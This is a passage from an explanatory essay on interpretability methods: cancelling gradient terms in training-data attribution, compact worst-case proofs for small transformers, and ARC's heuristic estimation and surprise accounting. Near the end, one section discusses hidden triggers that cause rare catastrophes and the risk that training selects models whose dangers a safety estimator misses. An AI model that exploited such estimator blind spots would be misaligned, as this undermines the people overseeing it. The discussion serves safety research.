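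This is strong evidence that word embeddings were a better choice than the last layer in BERT, but weaker evidence that cancellation was the reason. Yeh and colleagues also suggest that the last layer keeps too little detail about a sentence to measure similarity well. One training sentence was among the 20 strongest proponents or opponents for 39 of 40 test sentences. Replacing last-layer similarity with a simple measure of shared words closed between a third and three fifths of the gap on toxic comments and news, but didn't help on sentence inference.

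### A theorem in favour of keeping them

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, replied with a theorem and a larger set of experiments. The theorem concerns two training examples, one noisy (with a wrong label) and one clean, and two parameters like w and b, where b's gradients cancel almost completely. It states that for some validation example, held out from training, the scores of the noisy and clean examples are further apart with both parameters than with w alone.

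Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the gradients for w on the noisy, clean and validation examples, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ the gradients for b. Leaving out the learning rate, the gaps between the two scores are

with w alone: |a₃(a₁ − a₂)|
with both: |a₃(a₁ − a₂) + b₃(b₁ − b₂)|

Training adds the gradients of different examples, but we distinguish two examples by subtracting their scores. If b₁ is −4 and b₂ is 4, the sum is 0 and the difference is −8. Because these values are equal and opposite, b doesn't change during training, but it is good at separating the two examples.

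The proof works by contradiction. If no suitable validation example exists, then b's part of the gap must work against w's part on every validation example. Vitel and Chhabra rule this out because the two parameters' gradients "typically" point the same way on at least some examples. That is plausible, but it does not follow from the theorem's stated conditions, so it is an extra assumption.

If A is the noisy example and B the clean one, adding b can have very different effects, depending on the validation example:

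| Validation gradients for w and b | Noisy and clean scores, w alone | Noisy and clean scores, both | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | −0.1 and 0.3 | −1.3 and 1.5 | From 0.4 to 2.8 |
| 1 and −0.25 | −0.1 and 0.3 | 0 and 0.2 | From 0.4 to 0.2 |
| 1 and −3 | −0.1 and 0.3 | 1.1 and −0.9 | From 0.4 to 2.0 |

The theorem shows only that a suitable validation example exists, not that adding b usually helps. Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that the gap can also shrink. They define the gap as an absolute value, so it can grow even when the scores become misleading. With validation gradients of 1 and −3, the noisy example gets the higher score, so removing low-scoring examples would discard the clean one. The theorem refutes the claim that strongly cancelling parameters always make scores less informative, but Yeh and colleagues made the weaker claim that such parameters "may not be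 ideal".

### Looking for planted errors

In their experiments, Vitel and Chhabra used eight language-understanding datasets, with up to 4,500 training examples from each, and flipped 20% of the labels at random. They fine-tuned four models, scored every training example by its influence on a validation set, removed the lowest-scoring 30% and trained again. They repeated this ten times with different random selections. With 4,500 examples, 900 labels are wrong, so removing 1,350 examples at random would catch about 270 of them, while perfect scoring would catch all 900.

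Like Yeh and colleagues, they found that gradients cancel least in the word embeddings. In Mistral 7B, the average ratio was 3.5 for the embeddings, about 16 to 18 for the attention layers and 20.5 for the classification head, the final layer that outputs the answer. These ratios come from a single checkpoint, so their size can't be compared with that of the earlier ones. But cancellation hardly predicted the retrained models' accuracy. Across three models and several scoring methods, the rank correlations between the two lay between −0.4 and 0.3. If cancellation were the main problem, they should have been clearly negative.

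How the scores were combined mattered more. TracIn gives each training example a separate score for every validation example, and researchers usually average them. Suppose a noisy example scores −1, −1 and 5 on three validation examples, and a clean one scores 0.5 on each. The noisy example has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, because of a single large score. Vitel and Chhabra propose voting instead. For each validation example that the model gets right, the training example with the lowest score receives the most votes for removal, the next lowest receives one fewer, and so on. With one vote per validation example, the noisy example above would receive two votes and the clean one would receive one.

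For Mistral 7B on QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy after filtering with TracIn was as follows:

| Parameters used | Averaging | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 79.4% | 82.2% |
| Attention layers 0–7 | 80.4% | 83.5% |
| Attention layers 8–15 | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| Attention layers 16–23 | 74.4% | 83.6% |
| Attention layers 24–31 | 73.0% | 83.3% |
| Classification head | 71.0% | 83.8% |
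| All layers | 72.1% | 84.4% |

Removing examples at random gave 76.9%, and removing all the wrong labels gave 87.1%. With averaging, the embeddings beat the head by eight points, and using all layers was worse than removing examples at random. These results look much as Yeh and colleagues would predict. With voting, the head did slightly better than the embeddings, and using all layers did best. So the strongly cancelling head contained information about which labels were wrong, but averaging had hidden it.

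This result does not hold in every setting. With voting, the head gave higher accuracy than the embeddings on five of the eight datasets, but on two of the others the head did worse than random removal. Voting also tended to hurt a different method, which scores examples by the cosine similarity of their gradients. In Llama-3.2 1B, no group of layers gave averaged scores that beat random removal.

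Vitel and Chhabra conclude that middle attention layers are often the best choice, though the best layers varied with the model and the method. In RoBERTa, for example, averaged TracIn scores worked best with the word embeddings. Vitel and Chhabra froze the embeddings during fine-tuning and calculated gradients for them only afterwards, whereas Yeh and colleagues trained them in most of their experiments. Freezing may have put the embeddings at a disadvantage, but probably not a decisive one. In a separate test with frozen embeddings and little overlap in wording, Yeh and colleagues still found that embedding scores were better than last-layer scores.

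### Deciding whether to drop a parameter

A term that cancels over a whole dataset can still distinguish individual examples. Before dropping such terms, an investigator can test the decision on a task with known answers:

1. Flip a known set of labels at random and train the model on the altered data.
2. Score the training examples with the cancelling parameters and without them, using the same method of combining scores.
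3. Count how many of the flipped labels are among the lowest-scoring 30% in each case.
4. Retrain after removing those examples, and compare the results with random removal.

Vitel and Chhabra call the count in the third step the noise detection rate. Computing it requires no retraining, and it predicted final accuracy much better than cancellation did. Its rank correlations with accuracy were between 0.4 and 0.7 for averaged scores. For voting, they reached 0.9 in one case but were only 0.2 in another, so the retraining step is still worthwhile.

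The test should also match the purpose of the explanation. Yeh and colleagues looked for the few training examples that most affected one prediction, while Vitel and Chhabra removed nearly a third of the data to improve accuracy overall. A layer could suit one purpose but not the other. Neither team repeated the other's main test, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

Neither study isolated the effect of cancellation, because layers also differ in depth, size and how many examples use them. A cleaner experiment would divide the parameters within one layer into groups with high and low cancellation but similar total gradient size, then leave out one group at a time. Removing the biases came closest, but it also changed the total gradient size.

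It is also unclear how far the results extend to other errors and tasks. Randomly flipped labels are easy to check, but real labelling errors often follow a pattern. Yeh and colleagues found groups of similar news stories, such as some about golf's Ryder Cup, that seemed to share labelling mistakes. The gradients of such stories may reinforce one another instead of cancelling. Yeh and colleagues also limited their claim about the last layer to models trained as classifiers. Vitel and Chhabra tested two models on text generation by checking whether scores linked test prompts to training examples of the same category. Early layers were consistently weaker in these tests, but the best layers again depended on the model, the data and the method.

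## What can be claimed about the terms left out

Anyone who leaves small terms out of an explanation makes a claim about their combined effect. A worst-case claim allows for all of them counting against the answer at once. A typical-case claim assumes that the terms are independent and therefore largely cancel. A measured-case claim covers only how the terms behaved on the inputs tested.

These standards give very different results for the tail of 400 terms of size 0.05. Suppose that the terms an explanation keeps put the correct token 4 logits ahead of its nearest rival, and that in 1,000 tests the tail never shifted this lead by more than 3.1:

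| Standard | Shift from the tail | What follows for a lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Up to 20 | No guarantee |
| Typical case | About 1 | The tail reverses the answer on about one input in 32,000 |
| Measured case | At most 3.1 in 1,000 tests | With 95% confidence, the tail reverses the answer on fewer than 0.3% of similar inputs |

The worst-case limit always holds, but it is too loose to rule out a reversal when the lead is below 20. The typical figure is the square-root benchmark, which assumes that the terms are independent. If they instead fall into 20 groups that each share a sign, as in the sign-flip example, the omitted terms reverse the answer on nearly one input in five. The measured figure needs no assumption about the signs, but it applies only to inputs like those in the test.

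### Proving a limit for the worst case

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied the worst-case standard to a whole model. The task, Max-of-K, is to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiments, a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63. This allows only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so they could run each model on all of them. They trained 151 models from different random starting weights, with an average accuracy of 0.9992.

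In these models, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. On the input 20, 22, 17, 5, the number 22 would therefore receive about 92% of the attention.

This description leaves out several small components, including one that makes attention depend on a number's position in the sequence. Its contributions to the attention score average about 0.31 in size, so they would seldom outweigh the step of 1.24 between neighbouring numbers. When Gross and colleagues set this component to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. That difference is much smaller than the variation between models, so removing the component had no clear effect on accuracy and, by that measure, the description can omit it.

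A proof has to meet a stricter standard. Gross and colleagues wanted a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy that took much less computation than running every input. They describe their approach as pessimal ablation, which replaces the unexplained parts with whatever values do the most harm, whereas ordinary ablation gives average-case evidence. If the model's answer is still right, the input counts as correct. Otherwise it counts as an error, even if the original model gets it right.

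The cubic proof, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, relies on attention taking a weighted average. For the input 5, 9, 20, 12, the proof keeps the largest number (20) and the last one (12, where the model makes its prediction). It then checks simpler sequences such as 5, 5, 20, 12 and 9, 9, 20, 12, with the first three numbers in the least favourable order. If the model is right on every such sequence, it must be right on the original input. The proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.9531 with about four million times fewer operations than running every input.

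Faster proofs have to merge more cases. For example, the direct path's contribution depends on the last number, while the contribution copied by attention depends mainly on the largest. A sub-cubic proof can find the most harmful direct contribution once and use it everywhere, instead of checking every pair. This saves time, but it may combine values that never occur on the same input.

The cost is greatest for terms that cancel. Suppose that f is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, while g is about −10 when y = 1 and about 0 when y = 2, varying by up to 1 in either direction for other reasons. The sum is never below −1. If a proof minimises f and g separately, it combines f = 0 with g = −11 and gets a limit of −11, although no value of y produces both. The remedy is to add the average of g for each y to f before minimising. The opposing parts then cancel first, and the limit is −1. Gross and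 colleagues call this the mean+diff trick, and it doubled the accuracy they could guarantee:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 0.349 | 2²¹ |
| Simplified attention scores, careful error limit | 0.675 | 2²² |
| Simplified attention scores, crude error limit | 0.284 | 2²² |
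| Simplified direct path, careful error limit | 0.633 | 2²¹ |
| Simplified direct path, crude error limit | 0.0000034 | 2²¹ |

The proof in the last row guarantees a correct answer on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. The low values show how much harm from the omitted parts the proofs failed to rule out. They are not evidence that those parts do harm, since all the rows describe the same models. That amount depends partly on the interpretation. Several of the proofs treat the attention scores as a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, and their guarantees were tighter for models in which this pattern was more dominant.

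### Why small errors multiply into a useless limit

That single pattern is an excellent approximation. It is about 600 times stronger than the next one in the matrix of attention scores between tokens. But this matrix is the product of four others, and multiplying them out is one of the steps a fast proof tries to avoid. Gross and colleagues therefore also tried approximating each of the four separately. Each approximation leaves a small error, and

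(A + a)(B + b)(C + c)(D + d) = ABCD + 15 terms that contain at least one error

A proof that uses only the sizes of the errors has to assume that all 15 terms reinforce one another and allow for the worst case inside each matrix product. Suppose the four error matrices have entries of size 0.1 with independent random signs, and each multiplication sums over 32 dimensions. An entry of abcd is then a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms of size 0.0001. It could be as large as 3.3, but its typical size is about 0.018. The worst case is 181 times the typical case, and each further multiplication of this kind would multiply this ratio by √32, or about 5.7.

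In the real models, the upper bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the error itself, so the resulting guarantee was worthless. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. They speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up across a network. If so, useful guarantees would be even harder to prove for deeper networks than for the one-layer models they studied. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with typical-case ones.

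### Presuming independence

*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), takes up that suggestion. ARC, which funded the work on compact proofs, argues that provable guarantees will not scale to large networks. A proof must account for every way the parts could interact, and a lack of structure is very hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives this answer at once.

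ARC proposes to assume there is no further structure until someone points it out. Researchers who study networks already do this informally. If one unit detects curves and feeds a later curve detector, they usually conclude that the earlier unit helps the later one. To prove it, they would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere that cancels the first unit's contribution. In practice, they assume there isn't one unless they have a reason to look.

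Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state the underlying rule for two events. If we can estimate the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how they are related, our best guess is

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If the primality of x and x + 2 were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, and infinitely many in total. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so more likely to be prime. This and the other known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

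The same argument also implies, with probability 1, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1. In fact, 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. A calculated probability covers chance, but not the possibility that someone will notice a relationship that changes the whole estimate. For the tail of 400 terms, the spread of 1 describes chance, but discovering that the terms share signs in groups of 20 would change the spread itself.

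A small logical circuit shows how a shared input can cause such an error. Two AND gates feed an exclusive-or (XOR) gate. Treating every gate's inputs as independent, each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, so the circuit should output 1 with probability

(3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64 ≈ 0.47

The true probability is 2/8. The AND gates share an input, so they agree more often than independent gates would. A better estimate would account for this correlation and presume independence only for what remains.

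For the Max-of-K models, ARC produced an estimate of this kind by approximating the error terms instead of finding their worst values. The estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proven limits were but, unlike a proven lower limit, an estimate can be too high.

### Surprise accounting

If an explanation may presume that the rest is random, we need a way to tell whether it has found enough structure. ARC's answer is to add up what remains surprising:

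total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

ARC measures both parts in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a fair coin toss. The first part, the surprise of the explanation, grows by roughly one bit for each yes-or-no choice that had to turn out a certain way. The second part measures how unlikely the observed behaviour still is once we accept the explanation. A longer explanation is worth having only if it reduces the second part by more than it increases the first.

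The Alignment Research Center works through this for a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Eight inputs feed two halves of seven gates each, and a final OR gate combines the halves. The gates look randomly chosen, but the circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 heads in a row, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

One partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Specifying that the gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits.

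The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each gate input in one half corresponds to one in the other half, which makes 15 pairs. In the eight pairs at the start of the circuit, exactly one member passes through a NOT gate, so the two halves start with opposite values. In the other seven, either both members do or neither does. If two corresponding gates are an AND and an OR, their outputs are still opposite, but if both are the same type, their outputs agree half the time. An investigator who assumes that the gate types are random would therefore expect the correlation to halve at each layer, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125. This raises the expected share of TRUE outputs from 0.75 to 0.78125. The pattern requires another 15 bits and saves just over 15.

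Finally, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Including this takes 7 more bits and completes the explanation, because it shows that one half is the exact negation of the other, and "something or its negation" is always true.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
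| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the complete explanation depends on it. An investigator who judged each discovery by how much it immediately lowered the total might well discard the pattern as a coincidence.

ARC also suggests a way to tell when to stop looking for a better explanation. The circuit's designer chose one half at random, copied it in negated form and joined the halves with an OR gate. Those steps account for the 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better one. In general, if an explanation's total surprise matches the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, the rest can be treated as random.

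### Pricing a tail in bits

The same accounting can make "the rest is noise" a testable claim. For a tail of 400 terms of equal size, the claim is that their signs are like coin tosses, which leaves 400 bits of surprise. An explanation of the signs with a lower total number of bits would refute the claim.

One rival explanation is that the tail leans in one direction. To use it, the investigator has to state how many of the 400 terms are positive. This costs log₂ 401, or about 8.6 bits, and the remaining surprise is the logarithm of the number of ways to choose that many terms. Another rival is that the terms form 20 groups that share a sign:

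| Tail | Explanation | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 209 positive terms, 191 negative | Random signs | 400 |
| 209 positive terms, 191 negative | A stated number of positive terms | 403 |
| 260 positive terms, 140 negative | Random signs | 400 |
| 260 positive terms, 140 negative | A stated number of positive terms | 378 |
| 20 groups that share a sign | Groups already known from the network's wiring | 20 |
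| 20 groups that share a sign | Groups listed term by term | About 1,750 |

The noise claim holds for the tail with 209 positive terms, because describing the lean takes more bits than it saves. It fails for the tail with 260, where describing the lean saves 22 bits overall. The last two rows show how counting bits guards against invented structure. If the groups follow from something already established, such as which earlier token each component reads, 20 signs are enough to explain the whole tail. But if the investigator formed the groups by looking at the signs, listing the groups takes far more bits than it saves.

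A claim that the omitted terms are noise is still provisional after it survives testing, because someone may later find a better explanation. But it is more useful than an untested claim, because readers can tell what evidence would overturn it.

### When the parts share a hidden cause

The presumption of independence is most dangerous for rare events, which are also what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) most wants to estimate. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

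The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ random samples. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would take only about three million.

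Suppose that a hidden trigger produces all three conditions together on one input in a billion. Each condition's probability rises by only 0.1%, which three million samples could not detect. The true probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher than the estimate. The investigator can measure every part accurately and still get the answer badly wrong, because the error comes from how the parts are related.

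ARC replies that the investigator in this example learned of the independence from the structure of the model, and that a thorough search should find a shared cause if there is one. That is a reasonable goal, but it makes the search the difficult part. ARC also wants the estimator to be robust against adversaries. This is essential if the model is trained to lower the estimate, since training could otherwise favour models whose dangers the estimator misses.

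A selective search can mislead even if every argument in it is valid. Christiano and colleagues give the example of three unknown numbers, each either +1 or −1. With no information, the best estimate of their sum is 0. If someone proves that one of them is +1, the estimate should rise to 1. But if the other two are −1, the true sum is −1, and the error has grown from 1 to 2. An investigator who explains only the helpful terms in a tail can shift the estimate in the same way.

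Christiano and colleagues also list six properties that a sound method for combining such arguments should have, but they knew of no method with all six. For example, its estimates should add up consistently and should not change when an argument is repeated. Surprise accounting is informal in places too. In the circuit example, ARC counts bits for each matching pair of gates but none for the idea of comparing the two halves. This omission hardly matters when the total falls from 107 bits to 23, but it could reverse a result as close as 403 against 400.

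A reply to the essay *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that a precise rule for scoring explanations could exist. Ordinary training already has to balance memorising separate facts against finding a theory that covers them, so a suitable rule might do the same for explanations. This analogy makes such a rule plausible but doesn't show what the rule would be.

ARC also says that an explanation of a network could be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to understand. It accepts this because it wants an algorithm, not a person, to read the explanation. The method may produce a good estimate of what the tail does, but only by keeping a detailed record of it, which is a serious limitation for anyone who hoped to summarise a model with a few large terms.

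### Competing with random sampling

Since 2025, ARC has judged its methods by whether they can match random sampling. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that, for any type of network, some algorithm can estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling in about the same computing time. The algorithm may use an explanation about as long as the network's list of parameters. It must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it works out the answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. ARC says it has no formal definition of this term.

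The Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrates the distinction with a network that outputs 0 or 1. Suppose a simple argument predicts an average of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would change the prediction only for those 100 inputs and, if inputs are 20 bits long, return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. This estimate seems wrong, because the test results are strong evidence against the simple argument. ARC replies that if the network always outputs 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator needs to be given it. The measured standard gives the better answer until the estimator has that explanation.

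An explanation could also just state the average without explaining it. ARC therefore requires the estimator to work for a family of randomly chosen questions about the network, so a single stored number is not enough.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved this for one kind of network, MLPs with random, untrained weights. They estimated each network's average output without running it on any input. Their method describes the activations in each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, up to a chosen order K, and drops those of higher order.

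Dropping these terms is safe only if they are small. In a network with n units per layer, the covariance between two different units is typically around 1/√n, or about 1/16 with 256 units. Later terms of the calculation contain its square and cube, about 1/256 and 1/4,096, so they can be left out with little effect on the result. But a unit's covariance with itself is around 1, and powers of 1 don't shrink, so Wu and colleagues handle repeated units separately. With this and a related adjustment, the error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the networks became wider, but it stopped falling with width when they removed both.

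For networks of width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the unoptimised programs often took longer to run than sampling.

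The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. Drawing that many samples is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. Their method still had a relative error below 30% when the probability was 100 times lower. Relative error is the right measure here because a guess of zero already has a tiny absolute error for a very rare event, as *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out.

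Some forms of sampling are also stronger than drawing inputs at random. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about earlier work on small transformers, reports that methods based on a model's internals beat plain sampling, but that importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to produce a rare event, did better than both.

Depth remains a problem even for random networks. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and invites others to improve on them by any means, including sampling. The task in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* uses networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, and submissions close on 17 October 2026.

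Leaving out high-order terms is harder to justify in a trained network than in a wide random one, where they are small because nothing has selected the weights to make them large. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that training can make particular high-order terms much more important. It does not expect the existing method to work for an MLP whose second layer has been trained, because the largest cumulants may no longer be the low-order ones. ARC hopes to give the estimator "advice" about which high-order terms to keep, updated at every training step, but it has not yet developed a general way to do this.
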